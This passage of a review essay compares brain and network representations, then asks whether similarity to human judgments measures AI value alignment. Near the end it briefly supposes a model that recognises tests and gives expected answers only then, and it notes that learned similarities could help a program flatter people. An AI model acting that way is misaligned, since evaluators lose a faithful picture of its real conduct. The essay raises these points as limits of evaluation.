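If the right design scores 0.9 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.2. The index was higher for photographs and synthetic objects than for images of texture and noise, even in early layers. At the time, Brain-Score used texture and noise images to compare models with V1 and V2.

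Neuroscientists would like to know whether the brain does something more like convolution or more like a transformer's attention, though they don't expect a candidate model to have exactly the brain's design. In a harder test that was closer to this question, Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three target networks, leaving the target's own design out of the candidates. The two families' scores did not differ significantly in 15 target layers for CKA and 10 for regression.

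These tests measure whether a score can identify an architecture, but two different architectures could learn to perform much the same computation. Other researchers have argued that a ResNet resembles a recurrent network unrolled in time, so confusing ResNet18 with CORnet-S may partly reflect a real similarity (although ResNet18, unlike an unrolled network, doesn't reuse its weights from step to step). Either way, a high score is poor evidence for claims about architecture.

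Real recordings make identification even harder. Han and colleagues also scored a range of trained networks on monkey data, and in V2, V4 and IT the standard deviation of the scores was only about 0.02. AlexNet predicted the monkeys' neurons as well as it predicted another AlexNet, or slightly better. AlexNet can't be more similar to a monkey's brain than to another AlexNet, so a score must depend heavily on how predictable the target is.

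### Why simple features dominate

Such similar scores may arise partly because a network's simplest features account for most of the variance in its activity. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a small network learned to report two independent features of its input. One was easy to compute, as a weighted sum of the inputs, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, using the same kind of simple readout for each as its last step. But in the layer just before that readout, the easy feature explained over half of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

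A gap this large can hide half of what a network does. If these two features were the layer's only dimensions, a model that had learned only the easy one would get an R² of 0.91 and, by the formula given earlier, a CKA of 0.995. Lampinen and colleagues found the same problem with RSA. A network that had learned both features looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one, and very different from those that had learned only the hard one.

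This is partly because networks learn easy features first. When researchers trained a network on the hard feature before the easy one, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The rest of the gap comes mostly from the number of ways to represent a nonlinear feature. All the natural ways to represent a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear map, but XOR has several that are not, as the comparing and counting networks show. Networks that have learned the same hard function can therefore have dissimilar representations. In one experiment, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs.

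This also affects noise ceilings based on agreement between individuals. If two brains represent an important feature in incompatible ways, neither will predict the part of the other's activity that reflects it. A model could then match a brain as well as another brain does, and so pass the NeuroAI Turing Test on that measure, without computing the feature.

The experiments use small networks and artificial tasks, though Lampinen and colleagues cite similar biases in larger networks trained on more natural data. Whether brains have these biases is an open question. A high score is still informative despite them. The network that learned both features looked like the easy-feature networks because it also computed the easy feature, so the score reflected a real similarity but not everything the network computed.

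In principle, a system's activity could reveal much less about its computation. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A system that worked this way could carry out a familiar computation while its activity looked meaningless to anyone without the key. Such systems are usually too slow to be practical, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that efficiency may be one reason brains and networks tend towards simpler, more similar representations.

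### Hard tasks may force the same solution

The strongest argument for inferring the same computation from a matching score is a more ambitious version of that suggestion. A hard task, unlike an easy one, has few solutions, so two systems that both solve it are likely to do so in the same way. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins made this argument informally in 2024, and Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn it into theorems in *Contravariance Theory*.

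When a task has more requirements, fewer solutions meet them all. For example, the two XOR networks agree on all four inputs in the table, but if both inputs are 0.5, the comparing network outputs 0 and the counting network outputs 1. If the task also specified the answer for that input, at most one of the networks could be right.

Yamins and Nayebi distinguish two degrees of similarity. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant converts the activity of one into the activity of the other. This is roughly what a perfect regression score shows. The layers are strongly aligned if each unit in one has a partner in the other with the same activity, apart from scaling.

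Their first theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, the units used for the task in the earlier layer must be strongly aligned. The proof depends on the nonlinear step between the layers, such as the common ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0 and so puts a kink in a unit's response where its input crosses zero. If a unit in one network mixed two units from the other, its kink would fall in the wrong place, and no later linear map could move it. A unit counts as used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its kink and the next layer gives it some weight.

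This leads to a definition of "hard". Let m be the smallest number of used units with which any network of the same design could reach a given level of performance, and let d be the number of units in the layer. Then

$$\text{share of units that match} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{d}$$

If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 700 of them, at least 70% must have a partner in the other network. If the task requires only 50, the theorem guarantees partners for only 5%.

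Under the second theorem, weak alignment at the last layer alone is enough for the match to spread backwards, layer by layer, until the units match throughout the network. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering". It requires the networks to be "minimal", meaning roughly that no layer has redundant units and the units in each layer compute functions distinct enough to tell apart. Even then there are exceptions, but they make up a negligible fraction of all possible weight settings.

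Real networks never match exactly, so the paper also gives an approximate version:

$$\text{share of units that match} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{e^2\prod_\ell L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\, d}$$

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, the mismatch at the last layer is 0.05 (e), and a mismatch can at most double with each layer back (L = 2). Suppose also that a match must have an accuracy of at least 0.9 (θ), where 1 is perfect. The formula then guarantees that at least 74% of units match five layers back, but it guarantees nothing six layers back. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated L for any real network, so nobody knows how many layers back the guarantee holds in practice.

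It is also unclear whether large models are minimal and whether their tasks are hard enough. Yamins and Nayebi argue that a model with far more weights than it needs may still use most of the units in each layer, since d counts units, not weights. Larger language models keep improving, which suggests that the extra units are useful. This argument is reasonable but indirect. Because m depends on the leanest network that could do the task, it falls whenever someone finds a narrower network of the same design that performs as well. The researchers suggest measuring m by removing units or retraining narrower networks. They speculate that evolution favours minimal networks in brains because these save energy.

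The second theorem assumes that the two systems' last layers already match up to a linear map, which seems the hardest condition to meet. Image networks and people still make noticeably different errors, so the mismatch in the last layer is probably not small. It is also unclear whether they solve the same task. On Brain-Score's IT data, among networks above about 70% ImageNet accuracy, the more accurate ones predict neurons less well, so doing better on a hard task doesn't by itself lead to the brain's solution. This is consistent with the theorems if the brain's task is something other than labelling photographs, but in that case they don't identify which task would produce convergence.

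The evidence is better for networks trained on the same task. Copies of an AlexNet-like network trained from different starting weights come close to weak alignment before each nonlinear step, become less aligned after it, and become more aligned again at the next linear step. Yamins and Nayebi cite a study of recurrent networks by Huang and colleagues, which found that harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more similar but their weights more different.

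In Yamins and Nayebi's account, hard tasks produce similar networks, but Lampinen and colleagues found the opposite. The two groups probably mean different things by "hard". A highly nonlinear feature can still be computed in several ways, especially if the network has more units than it needs. Yamins and Nayebi call a task hard only if it takes nearly all of the network's units.

If the conditions do hold, the choice of similarity measure matters less, because a perfect regression score would imply a match between units. Yamins and Nayebi call the search for the right measure "a bit moot". RSA and CKA would still need a correction because both are sensitive to duplicated units, which don't affect the task. In the ten-unit layer described above, replacing one unit with 100 copies of itself would lower CKA to 0.34, exactly as multiplying its activity by 10 did.

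### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Yamins and Nayebi's theorems compare solutions to the same task. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data, such as text and photographs, represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, because all their data come from the same world. Huh and colleagues speculated that the brain's visual representations are part of this convergence. The evidence that similarity grows with capability has since weakened, because correcting for chance removed much of the growth in CKA and Procrustes scores.

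*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a version of the hypothesis for JEPAs, networks that learn by predicting their representation of one view of something from their representation of another. It proves that JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if each training pair consists of two observations of the same scene. With other pairs, the representations may differ by a limited amount. Next-word prediction fits the same scheme, but its pairs are worse because they are parts of one document rather than two views of one scene.

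In experiments, a text JEPA with 109 million parameters matched image networks better than any language model tested, including ones with 72 billion parameters. Models that large can do much that a small text encoder can't, so a close match in representation evidently doesn't require similar abilities. The theorem also doesn't imply that a network starting from words and one starting from pixels reach the shared representation through similar processing.

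Cheng and colleagues reported in November 2026 that a rotation and scaling were enough to relate the representations of different language models, a result Trask (2026) cites in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*. This is evidence that language models converge, but it is weaker evidence about brains because the models have similar designs and training data.

In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to models that process video, sound and text together. Their predictions of brain activity, built from these models' internal activity, ranked first on the part of the Algonauts 2025 leaderboard that uses unfamiliar material. They also found a small set of internal features whose removal made the predictions worse. This shows which features the score depends on, but not whether the brain uses them in the same way.

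The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault sees clear signs that the convergence is incomplete in visual cortex. If the hypothesis held exactly, AI models would come to match the brain as they improved. Mineault (2026) notes in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that networks have explained only about half of the variance in inferior temporal (IT) neurons for a decade. More training data doesn't seem to close this gap. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) found that with more data, similarity to human behaviour kept rising while similarity to neurons levelled off.

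This predictive gap may overstate the difference between models and brains, because one monkey's brain doesn't fully predict another's either. Feather and colleagues found that the gap on common IT recordings is small by that standard.

Mineault also describes evidence that networks have many dimensions that IT lacks. It comes from reverse predictivity, which measures how well neurons predict a model's units. Networks trained to resist adversarial images do better on this test, so some of the extra dimensions may be fragile features that the brain avoids. Yet Chen and Bonner reported in 2025 that brains and many different networks share a small set of dimensions. Mineault thinks both findings can be true, because Chen and Bonner's method gave most weight to the directions with the most variance. Networks could share a small core with the brain and still have many low-variance dimensions of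 their own, which such a method would barely detect. The experiments of Lampinen and colleagues would also lead one to expect this.

### Evidence that reaches the computation

To find out what a system uses, researchers have to change something inside it. For example, they might hypothesize that the second hidden unit in the comparing network signals "b without a". To test this, they can run the network on the input 0, 0 but set that unit to the value it has for 0, 1. The output changes from 0 to 1, as the hypothesis predicts. The same swap doesn't change the counting network's output, because its second unit is 0 for both inputs. The swap therefore distinguishes the two networks, even though they give the same answers to all four inputs.

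Causal abstraction is a formal theory of such tests. A researcher writes a simple algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the network, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding part. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that passing is necessary but not sufficient to show the same computation, because several algorithms may fit the same network.

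Sun and Toneva offer a way to test whether two models share a mechanism without first working out what it is. They use interventions to find the parts of each model that don't affect its behaviour on a task, then alter those parts to produce variants with the same mechanism. Next they check whether each model's activity is closer to that of its own variant or to that of the other model. If the two models share a mechanism, a model's own variant should be closer only about half the time. If f is how often it is closer, the score, which they call congruity, is

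$$C = 1 - |2f - 1|$$

The score is 1 when f is a half and 0 when a model's own variant is always closer. So the test compares the difference between two models with the difference that one mechanism allows, and doesn't require a fixed level of similarity.

Sun and Toneva tested congruity on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-coded six procedures as transformers, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and trained 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure, averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting. Representational similarity can therefore track mechanism, given a suitable baseline, and they also prove conditions under which it does.

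They then tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models do this with one circuit and Pythia models with another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This result is less conclusive than the first because models in a family also share a design and training data, which could themselves make the models' activity similar. The method would be hard to apply to brains because nobody can produce variants of a brain that are known to work in the same way.

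Interventions can also mislead. Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually choose what to change with the same tools that favour simple features, so they may confirm the role of a simple feature and never test a complex one. A strong intervention can mask other mechanisms that normally contribute, making the one under study look like the only one.

Where researchers can't easily examine a system's internals, well-chosen inputs can reveal some of the same information. Han and colleagues suggest testing whether distant parts of an image affect each other's processing, which would help distinguish local from dense connections. Researchers can also use model metamers, which are different inputs that produce the same activity in a model. The inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1 are metamers for the comparing network but not for the counting network. With an image network, a researcher can start from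 random noise and adjust it until the network's activity matches its response to a photograph of a dog. If people see no dog in the result, the network ignores differences that matter to human vision. An ordinary benchmark could easily miss this, because natural photographs seldom include such pairs.

Images designed to control neurons test a model further, because it has to predict the effect of a change that the researcher then makes. In the Kempner Institute experiments described earlier, these images revealed differences between models that had seemed equally good at prediction. Still, controlling a neuron with images is a better test of what drives the neuron than of how the circuit produces the response.

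### Whether predictive models explain the brain

These questions have become more pressing as teams spend tens of millions of dollars on foundation models of the brain, large networks trained on vast amounts of brain data. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building such models in 2026. That November, the Journal of Neuroscience published a debate between Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton about whether accurate predictions of brain activity can lead to an explanation of it, and whether that explanation must include the body.

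Mineault holds that convergence is the default, so "divergence between capable neural networks and brains becomes a central object of study". On this view, a good predictive model is a baseline, and its failed predictions show where the brain's own constraints matter. But a model can also predict the right response for the wrong reason, and a search for failed predictions won't find those cases.

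Other researchers doubt that prediction does much to help explain a system. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald in *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026). In Nautilus' *AI is helping scientists explain the brain*, the researcher Engel warns that models that predict data well can have features that the real system lacks. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that a causal explanation requires researchers to measure and manipulate a system's parts, and that neither Brain-Score nor foundation models can replace that work.

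Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation should look like. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* gives the example of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse, which had only four variables. The equations predicted the shape of the impulse and explained it by describing how sodium rushes into the cell and potassium flows out more slowly. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, is extremely accurate but offers no comparable account that a person could reason with.

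Still, an artificial network is an easier black box to study than a brain, because researchers can record every unit, change any weight, and retrain the whole network under different conditions. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) proposes using AI models as biologists use flies and mice, as systems to perturb and modify. This approach doesn't assume that a model already works like a brain. Researchers can find a mechanism in the model and predict what would happen if the brain had the same one, but they then have to test the prediction in a brain.

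## Similarity to humans as a measure of value alignment

Some researchers hope that making AI systems more similar to people will also make them safer. This hope links representational alignment, which means judging the same things to be similar as people do, with value alignment. But representational alignment doesn't guarantee value alignment, since a successful fraudster sees the world much as the victims do and still cheats them.

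Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, illustrate why similarity to humans might be connected to value alignment by imagining a 16th-century alchemist and a modern chemist watching the same experiment. They divide up the world so differently that the alchemist would learn little from the chemist's examples, and they would struggle even to tell each other what they value. Griffiths's group at Princeton has since claimed, more specifically, that an AI system must take account of people's concepts to work out their values, and that human-like representations make values easier to learn. A separate group of neuroscientists and AI researchers claims that brain-like systems would at least fail in ways people understand.

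### Concepts before values

Someone who doesn't know what a bike lane is may stand in one, and an observer who assumes they do know might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue that AI systems are prone to this mistake. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches a person act and infers the rewards that would make those actions sensible. The standard method assumes that the person fully understands the situation.

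In their main example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but she can reach the bakery only through a building that she wrongly believes is locked. She goes to the restaurant, and the standard method concludes that she prefers it. Rane and colleagues instead infer Alice's rewards, R, together with her understanding of the map, M:

$$P(R, M \mid \text{path}) \propto P(\text{path} \mid R, M)\,P(R, M)$$

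Suppose the observer thinks Alice is equally likely to prefer either place and has an even chance of knowing about the unlocked building. If she prefers the restaurant, she will go there. If she prefers the bakery, she will still go to the restaurant half the time, because she doesn't know the way. After seeing her go to the restaurant once, the observer should therefore conclude that there is a one-in-three chance she prefers the bakery, rather than no chance, as under the standard method.

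Rane and colleagues tested both methods on simulated walkers in three mazes with shortcuts. In the hardest case, the walker didn't notice the shortcuts and could reach its preferred goal in only one maze. The standard method confidently chose the wrong goal, and the joint method chose the right one. Of 100 people who saw the same paths, 70% got this case right, and at least 98% did so in each of the three easier cases. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the standard one, but these correlations are based on only four cases.

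The experiment supports a slightly different claim from the one in the paper's title. The successful observer knows about the shortcuts and knows that the walker doesn't, so it has a good model of the walker's concepts without sharing them. An observer that shared the walker's ignorance would be more similar to the walker but could never point out a shortcut.

### Learning values from human-like similarity

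Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether human-like representations help a system learn values from feedback. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, and asked people to rate how moral each action was from 0 to 100. Other people rated how similar the actions were. A simple learning program then repeatedly chose from ten of the actions and received a reward close to the morality rating of its choice.

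The program predicted the ratings of untried actions from those of similar actions it had tried:

$$\hat{y} = K_*^{\top} K^{-1} y$$

Here y holds the known ratings, K the similarities among the tried actions, and K_* the similarities between tried and untried actions. Suppose the program has tried two unrelated actions, so K has no effect. People rated stealing candy 40 points below the midpoint and helping a neighbour 30 points above it. If the program treats stealing a quarter as 0.8 similar to stealing candy and 0.1 similar to helping a neighbour, it predicts −40 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.1 = −29 and avoids the theft. If the two similarities were swapped, it would predict +20 and might well steal the quarter.

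Wynn and colleagues ran the program with similarities from each of 20 language models. It had 1,000 turns to learn about one half of the actions, then chose among the other half without further feedback. On these new actions, similarities closer to people's led to more moral choices (a rank correlation of 0.63) and fewer choices rated below 50 (−0.69). Results were similar for eight of nine other values, including fairness and honesty. The exception was how difficult an action is, which probably depends too much on the individual.

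The results were more mixed during learning, when safety matters because the system doesn't yet know what people object to. More human-like similarities brought higher rewards for all ten values, but for four of them, including morality and compassion, they were also associated with slightly more bad choices. Wynn and colleagues explain that the extra bad choices were rated just below 50, while severely bad ones became much rarer.

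A control experiment showed a much larger effect. The program made about 38 immoral choices in 1,000 turns with people's similarity ratings, and 594 when similarity was based only on the length of the descriptions. So a suitable representation clearly helps. But human-like similarities also helped the program learn which actions raise a person's social status or popularity. They seem to make human judgments in general easier to learn, which would help a program flatter people as much as treat them well.

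The effect was weak in chatbots. When Wynn and colleagues had nine language models choose actions directly, similarity to people correlated at only 0.10 with reward and −0.16 with immoral choices. Most of the models averaged less than one immoral choice, which left little room for improvement. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the models' training on human preferences.

### The U-shaped result

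Sucholutsky and Griffiths predicted that a system could also learn well from people if it was very *unlike* them. They imagine a teacher who describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat or a truck?" If the student disagrees with the teacher about a share ε of such comparisons, each answer conveys

$$C = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

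bits of usable information. When they disagree 10% of the time, C is 0.53, and the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as one who always agrees. At 50%, the answers are useless. At 90%, C is 0.53 again, because the student can simply reverse every answer.

To test the prediction, researchers compared 491 image networks with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They then measured how well the networks learned 100 categories from 1 to 80 pictures per category. The networks most and least similar to people learned better than those in the middle, even after correcting for ImageNet accuracy. The same pattern appeared with photographs chosen to fool image networks. On one measure of similarity, the five most human-like networks were right 60% of the time, the five least human-like 31%, and the five closest to average similarity 10%.

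The theory may not explain the U shape, though. It predicts the worst performance at 50% agreement with people, whereas the "middle" networks just had average similarity to people among those tested. If they agreed with people more than half the time, as seems likely, the theory predicts steady improvement with similarity. Network design could explain some of the pattern instead. All the networks in one family, BEiT, had very low similarity to people and learned well from few pictures.

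A network can learn human categories quickly without being human-like, and making a very dissimilar network somewhat more human-like could make it worse at this. The benefit of similarity also depends on what the pictures show. Similarity measured on photographs of natural objects predicted about 20% of the variation in how well networks learned from one picture per category, but it predicted less for pictures of clothing and even less for handwritten digits. This is a reason to be cautious about extending the result from pictures to values.

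### Brains as a template for safe AI

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) make a broader case for similarity. Humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and they usually cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without disaster, and cooperate. If these abilities come from the brain's structure and learning rules, AI developers may be able to copy them.

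In a section of this roadmap, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that brain-like systems would also make fewer "alien errors", which no person or animal would make. For example, an image classifier that relies on backgrounds may label a cow on sand as a camel. Developers can fix any one such error, but they can't list them all in advance. Zador thinks a self-driving car would be unacceptable if it had a better safety record than human drivers but very occasionally swerved into a yard and hit a child. He proposes training AI in stages that follow evolution, from perception and movement to abstract reasoning, so that the remaining mistakes are ones people expect.

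How familiar an error is doesn't determine how much harm it does, although predictable failures are easier to guard against. Zador's example depends on preferring familiar errors even when they kill more people. Some of the most dangerous human failings, such as deceit and the abuse of power, are very familiar.

The roadmap also proposes training AI on brain recordings, which might reveal how a person reached a decision or whether they were being honest. Brain-tuned speech models have improved on some language tasks, but Mineault and colleagues knew of no work that clearly showed a benefit directly relevant to safety. One attempt to train language models on scans of people making moral decisions had no effect, possibly because there was too little data. Behavioural data is also much cheaper to collect than brain data. By one estimate, people's actions convey up to about 10 bits of information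 per second, while the best fMRI decoder in the roadmap's survey extracted about 7.

Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate. They therefore want to copy only selected features, such as robust perception and the ability to understand other minds. This is a good answer to the objection that a copied brain would have human vices, but it also means that overall similarity can't measure success, because a model would also score higher for sharing those vices.

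### Agreement with human moral judgments

A more direct approach is to ask models moral questions and compare their answers with people's. In 2023 Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 30 of the scenarios and four models, including Centaur, and found correlations of 0.97 to 0.99.

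These figures are less impressive than they sound, because people's average ratings of the 30 actions, on a scale from −4 to 4, were all near ±2 or further from zero. Rating every good action +1 and every bad one −1 would give a correlation of 0.99 with the published averages. The score therefore shows only that a model can tell good actions from bad ones in clear cases.

Schröder and colleagues then changed the meaning of each sentence while keeping most of its words, and 374 people rated either the original or the changed versions.

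| Original and changed wording | People's ratings | GPT-4o-mini's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to *shame* / *shave* him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Campaigned to free *wrongfully* / *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill *stray cats* / *rats* | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |

People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42 and Centaur's by 1.25. On the new sentences, the models' correlations with people fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. People's ratings of the old and new sentences correlated at 0.54, so a model could have scored about that well by giving each new sentence the rating people gave the old one. Some of the new sentences were odd (one involved closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito), and the models are old. Newer models' ratings may well reflect the changes, but the original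 test could not have revealed the problem in any model.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) kept the moral conflict in each story the same and changed how it was presented. They asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When a model judged an unchanged story again, its verdict differed about 8% of the time. Small edits, such as a different location, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than this chance variation. Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's usual language, changed 24.3%.

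Moving the instructions, or asking for an explanation before the verdict, also changed 22% to 23% of verdicts on unedited stories. Models that produced long chains of reasoning were sensitive to such changes too. In one story, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

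The study did not test whether people's judgments change in the same way, and people might also judge a story differently when it is told in the third person. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes experiments in which pleasant smells made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful, though critics dispute such findings. If human judgments are unstable too, some instability in a model may be human-like. Still, an agreement score from one way of asking depends on both the model and how the question is asked.

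Greater consistency would not be enough to fix this. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) distinguishes between giving the same verdict when the options are reordered and resisting a user's one-sided account. It reports that models trained on their own ratings of moral arguments became more decisive but also "pliable".

### Agreement with human preferences

Chatbot developers often rely on preferences instead. People read two answers to a prompt and choose the better one, and developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score s. The usual method makes the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B

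$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

so a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance. The reward model can then grade answers that nobody has read. Another option is to have a language model act as the judge.

The result depends heavily on the choice of reward model. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) ranked thousands of language models by the scores that reward models gave their answers, and compared these rankings with the models' ranking on five ordinary benchmarks. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, the benchmark ranking correlated at only 0.15 with one reward model's ranking for helpfulness and 0.04 with another's. They then used smaller models to reweight the benchmark questions, giving more weight to those that predicted the reward models' preferences, which raised the correlations to 0.71 and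 0.33.

Task success and preference are quite different, and two reward models that supposedly measure the same preference can also differ from each other. The reference may not be directly human. To measure honesty, Gutierrez and colleagues used reward models trained on preference labels from GPT-4, so a high score means agreement with GPT-4's labels for what people should prefer.

Style can also decide which answer people prefer. In one case from *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark in which models state the moral of a fable, several models gave correct and very similar answers, but people preferred the longer, more discursive ones. The researchers suspect that participants compared the answers with each other despite instructions to judge each separately. This is only one example, but the chatbot imitators described earlier also won over crowd workers mainly with their style. Gutierrez and colleagues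 cite evidence that AI judges are biased too, favouring answers in certain positions and answers they wrote themselves.

### From agreement to safety

Even a score without these problems would reflect its raters' errors. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions with known answers, and the raters' majority answer is correct for 90 of them.

| Model | Right answers | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|
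| Copies the raters | 90 | 100 |
| Is always right | 100 | 90 |
| Repeats the raters' 10 errors and adds 10 of its own | 80 | 90 |

As in the earlier ten-item test, the perfect model scores lower than the copy. It also scores no higher than a model that gets 20 questions wrong. In a society that accepted slavery, a model would have lost points for condemning it.

Agreement with human raters can't show that a model's moral judgment is better than theirs, because better and worse judgments both count as disagreement. This limitation matters more as models improve. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a post on the Cosmos Institute's blog, concludes that current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Schröder and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above that of an expert ethicist, but those ratings are also preference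 scores and may partly reflect style.

Many moral questions have no agreed answer. On these questions, choosing the raters means choosing the values, as it does in opinion-matching benchmarks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million moral judgments, mostly from educated people in the United States. A model that matches this group may not match people elsewhere. According to the same source, models' moral judgments also agree with people's much better in some languages than in others.

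Agreement on a test may also disappear in ordinary use. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a verdict, the models blamed only the narrator in 38% of cases. When the researchers sent the story without instructions, that fell to 9%, and the models mostly offered support and practical advice. Another language model sorted these free-form replies into verdicts, which adds some error, but probably not enough to explain the drop. The models respond differently to a request for judgment than to a request for help, which is what most users send. Nothing suggests that the models were trying to deceive anyone.

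A model that recognises tests could give the expected answers when it detects one and act on other goals when it doesn't. A longer questionnaire wouldn't expose this, because every added question would still look like a test. Standard questions can also miss unexpected traits, including those a student model picks up from its teacher through data unrelated to the traits.

Finally, a system can predict what people value without acting on it. In the learning program of Wynn and colleagues, for example, predictions are proportional to the ratings the program receives, measured from the midpoint. If someone reversed the sign of every rating, the same human-like similarities should help it find the *least* moral actions about as quickly. The similarities describe which actions people consider alike, but the reward determines which ones the program seeks. Likewise, if a language model answers every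 moral question as people would, this shows that it can predict their answers, but not that those answers guide its actions.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments, and so may not adequately test the moral reasoning that models need in real use. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern, the facsimile problem, that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. They recommend combining tests that try to disprove a model's apparent competence with tests that look for positive evidence of it.

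### Similarity as one check among several

Most researchers who defend similarity claim less than these objections assume. Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)" for value alignment, and say nobody should use their ratings to benchmark models' safety or morality. They suggest using similarity to people to choose between model designs or training datasets, with developers still testing the finished system in other ways. According to Schröder and colleagues, Delphi's developers recommended combining such models with systems that explicitly state moral principles for people to read and check.

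A model's low agreement with people can also be useful evidence when people agree with each other. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models matched people in clear cases but became uncertain or exaggerated human biases in complex ones. If a model approves of an act that nearly everyone considers cruel, developers should find out why before they release it. Disagreement with a 55% majority on a hard dilemma is, by itself, only weak evidence about the model's safety.

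Developers could make this check more demanding by using pairs of questions, as Schröder and colleagues did. One pair would change the moral facts but keep most of the words, and another would change the words but keep the facts. A model would pass only if its judgments changed within the first pair and stayed the same within the second. People should answer both pairs too, since their judgments may not be perfectly stable. To learn whether the model's judgments guide its actions, developers would also have to give it real tasks in which the easiest way to succeed is an action it judged wrong.
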